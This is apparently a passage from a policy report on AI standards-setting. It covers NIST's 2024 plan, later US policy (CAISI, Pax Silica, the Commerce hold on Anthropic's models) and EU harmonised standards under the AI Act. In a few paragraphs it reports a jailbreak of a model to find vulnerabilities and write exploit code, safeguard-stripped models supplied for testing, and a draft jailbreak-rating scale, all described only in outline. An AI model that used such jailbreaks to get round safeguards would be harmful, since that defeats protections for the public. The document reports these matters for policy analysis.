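| Needs more science or maturity | Energy and other resource use; conformity assessment; test datasets |
| Needs significant foundational work | Explaining AI outputs; how people and AI systems work together; AI hardware performance |

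NIST thought that one subject that might be ready for standardization was the recording of metadata about a digital file's origins. A news agency could attach to each photograph a record of the camera, the time and every later edit, including any made with AI. Engineers can agree on the fields and format, and a tester can then open a file and check whether the record is there and follows the rules. Anyone can take a screenshot to make a copy without the metadata, which limits the standard's uses but does not make it incoherent.

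Explaining AI outputs is different because NIST found a significant gap in the evidence about which of the many proposed techniques help people, and with what. If a lender's model refuses a loan, one technique might attribute the decision mainly to the applicant's short employment history, while another points to the postcode. A committee could still write a standard that requires an explanation for every refusal, but lenders could meet it with explanations that were clear and wrong, and an auditor would have no agreed way to tell.

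Diplomacy can help countries agree on a format for a metadata standard, but it cannot answer the open research question that a standard for explanations depends on.

NIST put each topic in a single category and called it "ready" if at least one part was, so the label was generous in places. Testing appears in the top row, even though NIST wanted more study of the parts that matter most for frontier models: red-teaming, whether safeguards work and how to evaluate risks to safety. Watermarking, which hides a signal in the content itself, also needed more study, although it falls under the same heading as metadata.

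### Why private bodies should lead

NIST relied on private-sector-led bodies mainly because voluntary standards work only if companies choose to adopt them, and companies are more likely to adopt standards that their own engineers have helped to make workable. Voluntary standards can also change faster than law. NIST also argued that governments that direct standard-setting can more easily use it for industrial policy or geopolitical influence.

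The political reason is weaker than it looks because the two systems differ partly in degree. NIST listed funding for national delegations as a feature of top-down systems, but it also recommended spending American foreign aid to train people in partner countries to take part in standards bodies. There are good reasons for this, but a Chinese official could describe China's spending in the same words.

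A more serious difficulty is that private standards bodies work on what their members will pay for. Companies gain from a common vocabulary and from a management standard they can show customers. They have less reason to spend three years developing a test that might stop them from releasing a product. This may help explain why so few of the AI standards existing in 2024 concerned measurement. An agency that is "one among many stakeholders" can propose work on measurement standards but cannot make anyone do it.

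### What the comments asked for

NIST prepared the draft after a request for information in the Federal Register (2023), which drew more than 65 comments on AI standards. It published the draft on 29 April 2024, and a notice in the Federal Register (2024) gave the public until 2 June to respond. The draft received 57 comments. NIST lists OpenAI, Microsoft, Mastercard and the RAND Corporation among the commenters, along with the attorney general of Tennessee and 13 states.

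Industry largely approved of the plan. ANSI, which had an interest in its reliance on private standards bodies, sent a joint response on behalf of the standards community. Business Roundtable, an association of more than 200 chief executives, wanted standards to remain voluntary and led by industry. It warned standards bodies against writing standards before the science could support them, and it asked NIST to place more emphasis on the advantages of the American model over top-down ones. SIIA suggested grants to help small firms attend international meetings, and acknowledged that NIST might need new money or powers to provide them.

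Business Roundtable welcomed NIST's attention to social considerations, while TechNet, another industry group, feared that it would distract from consistent and unbiased testing. TechNet also wanted companies to have a say when governments discussed standards in meetings that companies could not attend.

Two organisations worried about extreme risks, ControlAI and Conjecture, sent comments on the last day. ControlAI's *2025 AI Action Plan Comments* (2025) describe it as a non-profit concerned with global security risks from advanced AI, including those of building superintelligence. Conjecture is a London company that works on AI safety.

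The Center for AI Policy, another safety organisation, praised NIST's analysis of which standards were needed and the obstacles to them, but disagreed about what should come next. It expected many companies to ignore voluntary standards, so it wanted Congress to require licences for advanced models and set minimum safety standards.

During the earlier consultation, Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models for dangerous behaviour, asked NIST to concentrate on aligning American and international standards for "dual-use foundation models", the order's term for broadly capable models that could pose serious risks to security or public health. *Response to the RFI related to NIST’s assignments under the Executive Order* (Schuett, Koessler and Anderljung, 2024) advised NIST to work with other countries' AI safety institutes and to coordinate with European standard-setting.

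The two sides had less to argue about in the plan itself than one might expect, because both wanted international standards with a sound technical basis. They disagreed about whether anyone should have to follow them, and NIST could not settle that question in a plan for voluntary standards.

NIST said it revised the draft in response to the comments and a discussion with its AI Safety Institute Consortium, a group of more than 200 organisations. TechNet had quoted the draft's statement that standards are more useful when they are grounded in science. In the final version, NIST added "stakeholders' real-world experiences" to that sentence, which brought it closer to what industry wanted, but it kept the social considerations that TechNet disliked. The plan also recommended bringing companies into existing talks between governments, as TechNet had hoped, and offering small firms training,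 though not the grants SIIA had suggested.

Safety groups got less of what they wanted. NIST proposed including standards in the partnerships of the US AI Safety Institute, which became a founding member of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024. But NIST did not create a separate priority topic for models that could help someone build a weapon.

### From shared science to compatible rules

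The case for the plan depends on a chain of reasoning, which NIST spread over several pages and left partly unstated:

1. If experts in different countries agree on the science, they can agree on standards.
2. If regulators in those countries build on the same standards, their rules will be compatible.
3. Suitable standards will be ready when regulators need them.
4. So work on shared science and standards will help to make national rules compatible.

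Encryption provides some of the best evidence that agreement on science can lead to agreement on standards. NIST chose the Advanced Encryption Standard through an open competition, which two Belgian cryptographers won, and products all over the world now use it. NIST cites an estimate that developing it had an economic impact of $250 billion over 20 years. Yet China standardised its own cipher, SM4, although its cryptographers read the same research. A government may want a standard it controls even when it has no scientific objection to someone else's, so getting countries to adopt a common standard takes trust as well as shared science.

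Regulators may not build on the same standard even when one exists. By 2024 ISO and IEC had published guidance on managing AI risk, ISO/IEC 23894. The European standards organisations aim to adopt international documents where they can, but NIST's survey of current work shows that they were writing a separate European standard on AI risk management. They did so because the EU AI Act is about harm to people's health, safety and rights, while ISO's approach to risk starts from an organisation's own objectives.

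Colorado's AI law, passed in May 2024, is some evidence to the contrary. It required companies that used high-risk systems to have a risk-management programme, and it named the NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001 as benchmarks. NIST had hoped voluntary documents would help regulators in this way, although this example comes from within one country.

The plan's biggest weakness is timing. The European Commission had asked for its AI standards by April 2025, nine months after NIST published the plan. An international standard proposed on the day the plan was published would have been ready in about July 2027, if it took the usual three years. Regulators with a law to apply cannot easily wait that long, so they write their own documents. Companies then build their procedures around those documents, and a later international standard has to compete with them. NIST recognized this danger and attributed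 some of the differences between national approaches to the shortage of international standards. It proposed starting the technical work sooner, which helps with the next set of rules more than with those already under way.

The argument is therefore strongest for definitions and test methods. It gives much less reason to expect governments to set the same limits, or a country without a law to adopt one.

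### After the revocation

President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. The Commerce Department's report on priority actions was due on 22 January, 180 days after the plan's publication. NIST had also promised an implementation plan for agencies' work during those 180 days.

Revoking the order ended the duties in section 11 but did not withdraw the documents agencies had already published. The AI RMF was safer than most of them because it predated the order and Congress had asked for it in a 2020 law. The national standards strategy also predated the order.

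NIST reissued the global engagement plan in April 2025 with what it called "minor editorial updates". The new abstract mentions neither the executive order nor the implementation plan. NIST had named USAID among the agencies that would pay for training and support in partner countries, but USAID stopped running aid programmes in July 2025.

The technical work continued in March 2025, when NIST announced a pilot project on "zero drafts", early texts that it prepares with public input and then offers to standards bodies as a starting point. It chose to start with testing AI systems and documenting models and datasets, both of which the plan had ranked as urgent and ready. Whoever writes the first draft often shapes the final standard, so the project may give the United States more influence than a larger delegation would.

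## American policy since 2025: exports, security and supply chains

Since 2025 the United States has kept working with other governments on AI, but its reasons have changed. The Biden administration planned to use common standards to make countries' rules compatible. The Trump administration wants allies to buy American AI, regulate it lightly and help keep advanced technology from China. It treats standards mostly as something to export along with the products.

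### The refusal in Paris

The change was already visible at the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, three weeks after Trump revoked Biden's order. About 60 signatories, including China, India and the European Union, endorsed a statement calling for open, inclusive, ethical and safe AI, but the United States and the United Kingdom declined to sign. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that he was "not here this morning to talk about AI safety" but about AI opportunity, and he warned against excessive regulation.

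The statement was not binding and set no tests, so the refusal had little practical effect on standards. But other governments could infer from it that Washington had lost interest in negotiating general safety principles. Sixteen months later, 34 other countries signed an American-led statement with Vance's preferred word, "opportunity", in its title.

### The AI Action Plan and the export programme

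The White House published *America's AI Action Plan* on 23 July 2025. *Allies and partners* (Scott and Pan, 2026) lists the plan's international aims as exporting American technology, countering Chinese influence in international bodies, strengthening export controls and coordinating on national security risks. The plan says that too many international bodies have promoted burdensome rules and vague codes of conduct. It calls on American officials to use their seats in those bodies to argue for innovation and against authoritarian influence. The absence of senior American officials from ITU's summit a year later fits poorly with that aim.

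The plan offered allies access to the full range of American AI but expected them to match American export controls. If allies sold rivals products that American firms were barred from selling, the plan suggested using measures such as secondary tariffs to make them comply.

On the same day, Trump signed Executive Order 14320, *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (White House, 2025). Its stated purpose includes ensuring that "American AI technologies, standards, and governance models are adopted worldwide". The order gave the Commerce Department 90 days to set up an export programme. Groups of companies can propose a "full-stack" package, which covers chips and data centres, data pipelines, models, security measures, and applications for a field such as healthcare. They must name the countries they want to sell to and the federal help they want. After consulting other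 departments, Commerce chooses which packages get priority for loans, guarantees, equity investment and political risk insurance.

The order also requires the State Department to develop a single strategy for exporting American technologies and standards. The department must help partner countries create "pro innovation" regulation. It must also look for foreign rules, including technical barriers to trade, that hurt American sellers. Under Biden's order, the department was supposed to develop common principles for regulating AI.

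Executive Order 14320 names no standard and does not explain how exports would spread one. They would most likely do so through customers' habits. Suppose a health ministry buys American cloud services, a diagnostic model and the software to monitor it. Its engineers learn the supplier's way of recording errors, and hospitals write their procedures around it. When the ministry later drafts a regulation, the easiest option is to require what the hospitals already do. The supplier's method is by then common practice, although no standards body has approved it and the ministry had no vote on its contents.

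In February 2026 Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, presented details of the programme at India's AI summit. Scott and Pan report that it will combine American products with those of partner countries' leading AI companies and offer finance through bodies such as the World Bank and the US Export-Import Bank. Local firms could then have some influence over what their country buys. Scott and Pan nevertheless found allies sceptical of American intentions, and recommended that the United States export products that meet safety and security standards it has written with its partners. The order permits but does not require this.

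### What CAISI does now

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the US AI Safety Institute into CAISI in June 2025. NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, which uses the centre's newest name, describes its current remit. CAISI is industry's main contact in government for testing and helps companies develop voluntary standards. It evaluates models for "demonstrable risks", such as help with cyberattacks or biological and chemical weapons. It also examines rival countries' models for hidden vulnerabilities, and in 2026 it assessed the Chinese models DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2.

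CAISI's remit includes guarding against foreign governments' "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies" and helping to ensure "U.S. dominance of international AI standards". Biden's strategy also valued American leadership in standards. The United States has only one vote at ISO and IEC, and announcing a goal of dominance makes it harder to win other countries' votes.

CAISI's work with developers has changed less than the way it describes that work. Anthropic and OpenAI signed testing agreements with its predecessor in 2024. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced further agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026, and said that the centre had renegotiated the older partnerships to reflect the AI Action Plan. The agreements let the government test models before and after release, and some tests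 can take place in classified settings. Developers frequently supply versions with some or all safeguards removed, because testers learn little about whether a model can help make a weapon if it refuses to answer. By May CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models that were still unreleased.

Outsiders can make little use of that record. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency. A foreign regulator could hardly accept an American evaluation in place of its own without seeing the method and the result. CAISI's joint work with other institutes in the International Network helps, but only the governments that take part benefit.

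The AI Agent Standards Initiative, launched in February 2026, is closer to NIST's earlier approach. NIST wants agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by operating other software, to act securely for their users and work with one another. Scott and Pan say the initiative does this by encouraging industry-led standards and open protocols, which are shared rules for how programs exchange information. A protocol could, for example, specify how a traveller's agent proves to an airline's agent that it may spend the traveller's money. Companies have more commercial reason to agree on that than on when an agent must stop and ask a person. Scott and Pan urged the United States to expand the initiative with allies and through ISO, where other countries would have a say in the result.

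### Pax Silica

The administration's main project with allies is Pax Silica, a State Department-coordinated effort to secure the minerals, energy, chips and data centres that AI depends on. Its seven founders were the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. Qatar and the United Arab Emirates joined next, according to the Hudson Institute (2026). Ten more partners, including Germany, the Netherlands and the EU itself, joined around the time of a summit in Washington on 25 and 26 June 2026, as the European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) confirmed. Kertai (2026), in *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution*, counted 25 signatories by August.

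Participants have produced three main texts, and not all of them have signed each one.

| Text | Date | Signatories | Main subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pax Silica Declaration | December 2025 | 7 at launch, 25 by August 2026 | Supply chains for AI and other advanced technology |
| Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership | June 2026 | The United States and 34 other countries | A pro-growth approach to AI and its regulation |
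| San Francisco Declaration | November 2026 | 10 | Protection of sensitive technology, infrastructure and supply chains |

The United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the UAE and the UK signed the San Francisco Declaration, but the EU did not. The declaration aims to combat the unauthorised transfer or misuse of technology, according to Combs's *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (2026). It provides for five working groups but imposes no immediate trade restrictions, according to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026). The Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily criticised the declaration in the title of its article *A Political Pact Cannot Put Brakes on Global AI Cooperation* (2026).

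Of the three texts, the November declaration is the closest to AI safety, because someone who steals a model can remove its safeguards, and no regulator can then recall it. But protecting a model from theft does not make it safe when its owner releases it. The December declaration is mainly about supply, and the June statement is about encouraging AI's growth. None of the three is a standard in the ISO/IEC sense.

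Some of the money comes from a fund under the CHIPS Act, the American law that subsidises chip-making. Tanner and colleagues report that in July the State Department invited applications for three projects worth between $1 million and $50 million each. The work begins with a pilot in Panama's ports, where a credential system would let officials confirm the origin of chip and mineral shipments and clear them faster. The system is a form of conformity assessment for cargo, and other Pax Silica countries could adopt it if the pilot succeeds. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) puts a proposed Pax Silica fund at $250 million, 25 times CAISI's current annual budget.

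### Executive Order 14409

In June 2026 the administration turned to the dangers of frontier models themselves, with an order concerned mainly with their ability to find and exploit weaknesses in software. Trump had delayed the order because he did not want to "get in the way of that lead" over China (Roll Call, 2026). Officials reportedly considered mandatory reviews but dropped the idea.

Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register, gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to design a voluntary framework for early government access to AI models. Under the framework, a developer can ask the government whether a model still under development counts as a "covered frontier model", which depends on the NSA's classified tests. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days, and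 the two can jointly choose which trusted partners get access next.

The order sets no minimum period for government access before trusted partners receive a model, and no interval between the partners' access and public release. A developer that planned to give a model to selected banks and power companies on 1 September could grant the government access from 2 August, from 25 August, or not at all.

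Tanner and colleagues noted that the order does not say what the government should evaluate during the 30 days, beyond identifying covered models. The order gives NIST only a consultative role, so the connection with CAISI's testing is unclear. The Congressional Research Service warned that developers might decline to take part, or that narrow criteria might exclude important models. It also saw a continuing shift from AI safety, such as giving models human values, towards AI security, such as defence against cyberattacks. The order also has no provision for sharing results with other governments, including allies, or accepting theirs.

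Section 3(c) of the order rules out using that section to create a mandatory licence. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department imposed a licence requirement under other legal powers.

### The hold on Anthropic's models

Anthropic released two versions of one model on 9 June 2026. Fable 5, for general use, had strong safeguards against misuse for hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected organisations that defend computer systems, under the Project Glasswing programme. On 12 June, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received a government directive that barred foreign nationals, in the United States or abroad, from using either model without a licence. The ban covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not reliably check its users' nationality in real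 time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

On 26 June, the second day of the Pax Silica summit, Commerce exempted certain trusted partners from the licence for Mythos 5, and Anthropic restored the model to a group of American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. Commerce lifted the controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that, in exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on protocols for future models. Lutnick kept the option of reimposing the restrictions.

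An administration official gave the government's reasons in Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Another company had claimed that it could jailbreak Mythos, or get round its safeguards, and officials had failed to persuade Anthropic to pause the release. They wanted the models locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences, which the official said could happen within weeks. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the legal grounds are a statute on emerging technologies essential to national security and a rule against exports that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

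Anthropic disputed the danger in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), which identifies the other company as Amazon and the model as Fable, not Mythos. Amazon's researchers had prompted Fable to find several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Every other model Anthropic tried could produce the same demonstration, including some of its own weaker models and the Chinese Kimi K2.7. If Fable posed no danger beyond this demonstration, the hold denied British and Japanese users a capability that a Chinese company already offered.

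The government had a better argument than that single demonstration. A way around a safeguard may allow more uses than its discoverers tried, and three days after the release officials could not be sure how many more. Mayer Brown accepted that the worry about foreign military intelligence was grounded in the models' reported abilities. But this is a stronger argument for a short pause for testing than for a ban on all foreign nationals, which the firm called unprecedented. Commerce had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software, without a transfer of the technology or source code, was not an export. The letter depended on Commerce already having power over remote access, which a pending bill in Congress would grant. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive.

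CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic relations, saw the hold as part of a pattern of pressure on Anthropic. Earlier in 2026 the defence secretary had labelled the company a supply chain risk after it refused to let its software be used for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. That dispute may have made the government less patient. But in the same month as the hold, officials also asked OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, and OpenAI complied, so their concern about powerful models was not limited to Anthropic.

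The UK's part in testing Fable did not protect British users' access to the model. According to Anthropic, UK AISI, the US government and private testers together spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards before its release, and none found a method that broadly defeated them. Supporters of international cooperation want this kind of joint effort, but no agreement required the Commerce Department to give the results any weight when it decided whether foreigners could use the model.

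The dispute also showed that there was no standard for rating jailbreaks. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others have begun to draft a scale that would score how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how little effort it needs and how easily others could find it. If Anthropic's tests were right, the jailbreak Amazon found would score low on the first measure. A common scale would have let the two sides argue about the same facts. Commerce would still have needed to decide what score justifies a ban, and it would have reason to check the scale, because the companies drafting it make the products it would rate.

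### What the hold did to allies' trust

Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's executive vice-president responsible for technological sovereignty, called the cutoff "another wake-up call" for Europe, and some European lawmakers spoke of an American "kill switch". Dean Ball, Trump's former AI adviser, said in Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026) that the government's readiness to cut off all foreign users showed that its decision-makers no longer cared about the strategy behind the export programme.

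Cameron Kerry was acting commerce secretary in 2013, when Edward Snowden's leaks revealed the extent of American surveillance. In *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models scorches its hopes*, Kerry (2026) compared the hold on those models to the government's response to the leaks. President Obama had reassured Americans that one surveillance programme did not apply to US citizens, which alarmed everybody else. Kerry thought the hold likewise treated allies as adversaries and encouraged them to respond in kind. He also criticised how quickly the administration had moved, within weeks, from opposing AI regulation to a voluntary review, cut from 90 days to 30 in negotiations, and then to shutting down the most advanced models. He wanted the United States to revive safety reviews through the International Network, including reviews of the leading models, and Congress to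 pass a law.

The hold was also hard to reconcile with the Pax Silica Declaration. According to the text posted by the Government of Lithuania, its signatories promised to "endeavor to provide access to trusted partners to the full stack" of AI technology. The UK, Japan and Australia had signed it six months before their citizens lost access. The promise was weak and not legally binding, but a hospital that builds its systems on an American model needs to know that the model will still work next month. Lutnick's explanation may not have reassured such users. He said the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with US interests (Fortune, 2026).

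It is harder to establish how much trust allies lost. Kerry cites 46 countries that are putting public money into some 135 projects to build their own AI, but projects on that scale take more than three weeks to start, so the hold probably did not prompt them. Scott and Pan described fear of an American kill switch on 1 June, before the hold. The EU and nine countries joined Pax Silica around the time of the June summit, while Fable was still switched off. This is some evidence against a general rupture, although signing a non-binding declaration on supply chains is a much smaller commitment than running a tax office on an American model. The hold probably did most of its damage by setting a precedent for a risk that had been hypothetical.

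### Trump's statements and the proposals in Congress

Trump's tone changed several times in the autumn. In September he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported in *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026). By early November he was saying "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026). On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's bad elements needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported in *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026). That position allows for voluntary standards but leaves very little room for the mandatory testing that 21 countries and the European Commission had called for in September.

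Some members of Congress want to go much further. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compared three proposals, none of which had become law by 4 December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards, while Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow.

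Any of the three could matter to foreign governments. The European Commission supervises general-purpose models under the AI Act, but it has no American counterpart with a general power to block a dangerous model. The two sides therefore have little basis for agreeing that one set of tests will satisfy both. A regulator in the Commerce Department could be that counterpart, though under the FRONTIER Act it would have no binding American safety standard to compare with the European rules. A law could also set out how the government decides to block a model, which neither Anthropic nor its foreign customers could find out in June. Trump would have to sign any such law, or Congress would have to override his veto.

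## Harmonised standards under the EU AI Act

A harmonised standard is a European standard that a recognised standards body writes at the European Commission's request to support an EU law. Once the Commission cites the standard in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette, a company that follows it gains a presumption of conformity. Regulators must then accept that the company meets the legal requirements the standard covers, unless they have evidence that it does not. In the United States, by contrast, following an AI standard rarely changes a company's legal position.

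### Which systems are high-risk

The AI Act's strictest requirements apply to high-risk systems. A system can be high-risk because of the product it belongs to or because of its use. AI that serves as a safety component of a medical device or a lift, for example, is high-risk if EU product law requires an outside body to assess that product. Annex III of the Act lists the sensitive uses, and the European Commission gives examples such as scoring exams, sorting CVs and deciding who can have a loan. A system on that list is exempt from the requirements if it does only a narrow preparatory job, such as putting CVs into a common format, unless it profiles people.

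Companies outside the EU must also comply if people use their system's output in the EU (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). An American vendor whose software ranks applicants for a job in Lyon therefore has as much interest in the European standards as a French vendor.

### From legal requirement to presumption of conformity

Since 1985, EU legislators have set "essential requirements" for products in general terms and left the technical detail to standards. For AI, this process has five steps.

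1. The Act states the requirements. Articles 9 to 15 cover risk management, data, technical documentation, logging, information for users, human oversight, and accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Article 17 adds a quality management system for the provider, the company that puts the system on the market under its own name.
2. The Commission sends a standardisation request to CEN and CENELEC, two private organisations whose members are national standards bodies.
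3. Their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, writes the standards. It dates from June 2021. National standards bodies appoint its experts, and the public can comment on each draft during an enquiry. A formal vote of the national members normally follows.
4. The Commission checks the finished standard against the law and its own request.
5. If the standard passes, the Commission cites it in the Official Journal, and the presumption begins.

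In February 2026, the European Commission described how it checks standards in a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. Its staff use a checklist, under which a standard should, for instance, be clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices and have reproducible tests. Seven officials also follow JTC 21's work as non-voting observers to point out legal problems early. After the Commission cites a standard, a member state or the European Parliament can still object, and the Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the citation.

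A harmonised standard provides a presumption of conformity only once the Commission has cited it. BSI, the UK's national standards body, published the first of these standards in July 2026, and its *Framework that sets out route for compliance with EU AI Act launches* (2026) described the standard as providing that presumption. It did not yet do so, because the Commission did not cite it until October.

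### What happens without a standard

A provider does not have to follow harmonised standards. If it doesn't, it has to show in its technical documentation how its own methods meet each requirement, and it bears the risk that a regulator disagrees. Large companies can manage this, but a small one may struggle even to work out what "an appropriate level of accuracy" means for its product.

The Commission can also adopt common specifications itself, which are technical rules that give the same presumption of conformity. The Act allows this if the standards bodies refuse a request, miss its deadline or deliver something inadequate, and if no suitable standard is likely to be cited within a reasonable time. Common specifications would bind companies more tightly than a standard does, because a provider that departs from them must justify its own solution as at least equivalent. In February the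 Commission had no plans to use this power, although the standards were already late. It preferred to issue guidance where necessary and to reconsider if the finished standards proved unsatisfactory.

Standards also affect who must check a system. The outside assessors are called notified bodies, and member states approve them.

| High-risk system | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Hiring, education, credit and most other uses in Annex III | The provider |
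| Biometrics, such as face recognition, if the provider fully applies cited standards or common specifications | The provider or a notified body, as the provider chooses |
| Biometrics in other cases | A notified body |
| AI in a regulated product, such as a medical device | Whoever the law on that product requires, often a notified body |

A vendor of hiring software can assess its own product whether or not it uses a harmonised standard, even though the Act classes such software as high-risk. A face-recognition company benefits more from the standards, because without them it has to pay for an outside assessment.

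### Risk management, from the law to a test

Article 9 requires risk management throughout a system's life. The provider must identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from foreseeable misuse, and reduce them to an acceptable level. It must also test the system against metrics and thresholds that it has set in advance, but the article gives no figures for these or for acceptable risk.

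Suppose a vendor sells software that ranks job applicants. One foreseeable risk is that the software rejects qualified people because of their age. The vendor tests it on 1,000 past applicants known to be qualified, and it rejects 50 of them, an error rate of 5%. But 30 of those 50 come from the 200 applicants over fifty, and the other 20 come from the 800 younger ones. The error rate is therefore 15% for the older group and 2.5% for the younger group, a difference that can't be seen in the overall rate.

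JTC 21 has split the instructions for applying Article 9 between two documents. EN 18286, on quality management, deals with the provider's organisation. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as a framework for governance, control over a system's life cycle, and documentation. For the hiring vendor, this would mean, for example, a written testing procedure, a person responsible for it and a record of the results. The second document, prEN 18228, covers risk management itself ("pr" marks a draft).

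To pass the Commission's checklist, the risk-management standard has to settle matters that Article 9 leaves open, such as how a provider chooses the groups to compare and how many cases it needs. Sample size alone can decide the result. If the vendor had tested only 20 older applicants, it would have had about an 18% chance of seeing no more than one wrong rejection, even with a true error rate of 15%. A vendor could therefore miss the problem by accident, or deliberately choose a sample small enough to make missing it likely.

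The acceptable size of a gap is harder to standardise, because the same document has to cover exam marking, face recognition and hospital software. JTC 21 will probably have to let providers set and justify their own limits, as NIST's framework and ISO/IEC 42001 do. In Europe, however, a regulator can reject the provider's limit and order the system off the market.

### Why ISO/IEC 42001 was not enough

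The Commission examined whether ISO/IEC 42001, an existing international standard for managing AI, could satisfy Article 17 and decided that it could not, although using it would have saved Europe time. The Commission found "foundational differences" between the two in the idea of risk and in the purpose of the management system.

ISO's management standards define risk as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, while the AI Act defines it as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. For a vendor of hiring software, wrongly rejecting 30 older applicants might be a minor risk in ISO's sense if few of them would find out and the vendor's customers were satisfied. Under the Act, the harm to those applicants counts even if it doesn't affect the vendor.

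A conscientious company could use the impact assessment in ISO/IEC 42001 to protect applicants well, so this contrast can be overstated. But a legal presumption also has to work for companies that would use the freedom that standard allows to accept more harm. Smith explains in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* that "quality" in the European document means compliance, which removes much of that freedom.

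JTC 21 made a similar choice in 2024, when it declined to develop two key standards jointly with ISO and IEC, including one on risk, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2024). The committee's programme still includes an ISO/IEC draft, 24970. The Commission's finding on ISO/IEC 42001 would also help the EU defend its choice under the WTO rule on international standards, which makes an exception for unsuitable ones. The choice makes compliance harder for companies that sell in several markets. They can reuse much of the work they do for an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, but the certificate gives them no presumption of conformity under the AI Act.

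BSI, the UK's national standards body, stayed in CEN and CENELEC after Brexit, so it has published EN 18286 as a British Standard even though no British law has an equivalent of Article 17. A British exporter can buy the document from BSI and use it to sell in the EU.

### Missed deadlines and the 2026 amendment

The Commission requested the standards before the Act was final, hoping to have them well before the duties for high-risk AI systems began. The European Parliament's research service reports that CEN and CENELEC missed both the original deadline and its replacement.

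| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2023 | The Commission requests standards for high-risk systems, due in April 2025. |
| February 2025 | Commission officials review all the drafts and find problems with their detail, scope and fit with one another. |
| June 2025 | The Commission replaces the request. The new deadline is August 2025, which CEN and CENELEC also miss. |
| October 2025 | CEN and CENELEC agree to skip the final vote on drafts that pass the enquiry. |
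| June 2026 | CEN and CENELEC approve EN 18286. |
| 8 July 2026 | The Parliament and the Council, which represents member states, sign Regulation (EU) 2026/1744. |
| 14 October 2026 | The Commission's citation of EN 18286 takes effect. |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties begin for the high-risk uses in Annex III. |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties begin for high-risk AI in regulated products. |

According to the recitals of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, late standards and slow preparations by national authorities made compliance harder than expected. The regulation postponed the Annex III duties by 16 months and the product duties by 12. The Commission had originally proposed to start the duties once standards or other support were ready, or on a final date if they were not. Legislators instead chose fixed dates, which companies can plan around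 but which apply even if the standards are not ready.

The amendment also changed which products the rules cover. AI in a product now counts as a safety component only if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. In a lift, a system that stops the doors closing on someone would qualify, while one that predicts demand to shorten waiting times would not. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported that the law exempts machinery from direct application of the Act and lets the Commission add AI requirements to the machinery rules instead. For medical devices, toys and other products, the Commission may limit particular duties under the Act if the law covering the product protects people equally well. Standards writers in those fields will now have to keep track of two laws, and which requirements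 fall under each can change.

### Finished, cited and missing

The list kept by Luxembourg's Portail Qualité shows how much JTC 21 still has to do.

| Document | Subject | Status in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | Finished and cited |
| EN 18274 | Skills of professional AI ethicists | Finished, not cited |
| CEN/CLC/TR 18145 | Environmentally sustainable AI | Finished technical report, not cited |
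| prEN 18228 | Risk management | Draft |
| prEN 18229, parts 1 to 3 | Logging, transparency and human oversight | Drafts |
| prEN 18281 | Testing the accuracy of computer vision | Draft |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | Draft |
| prEN 18283 | Bias | Draft |

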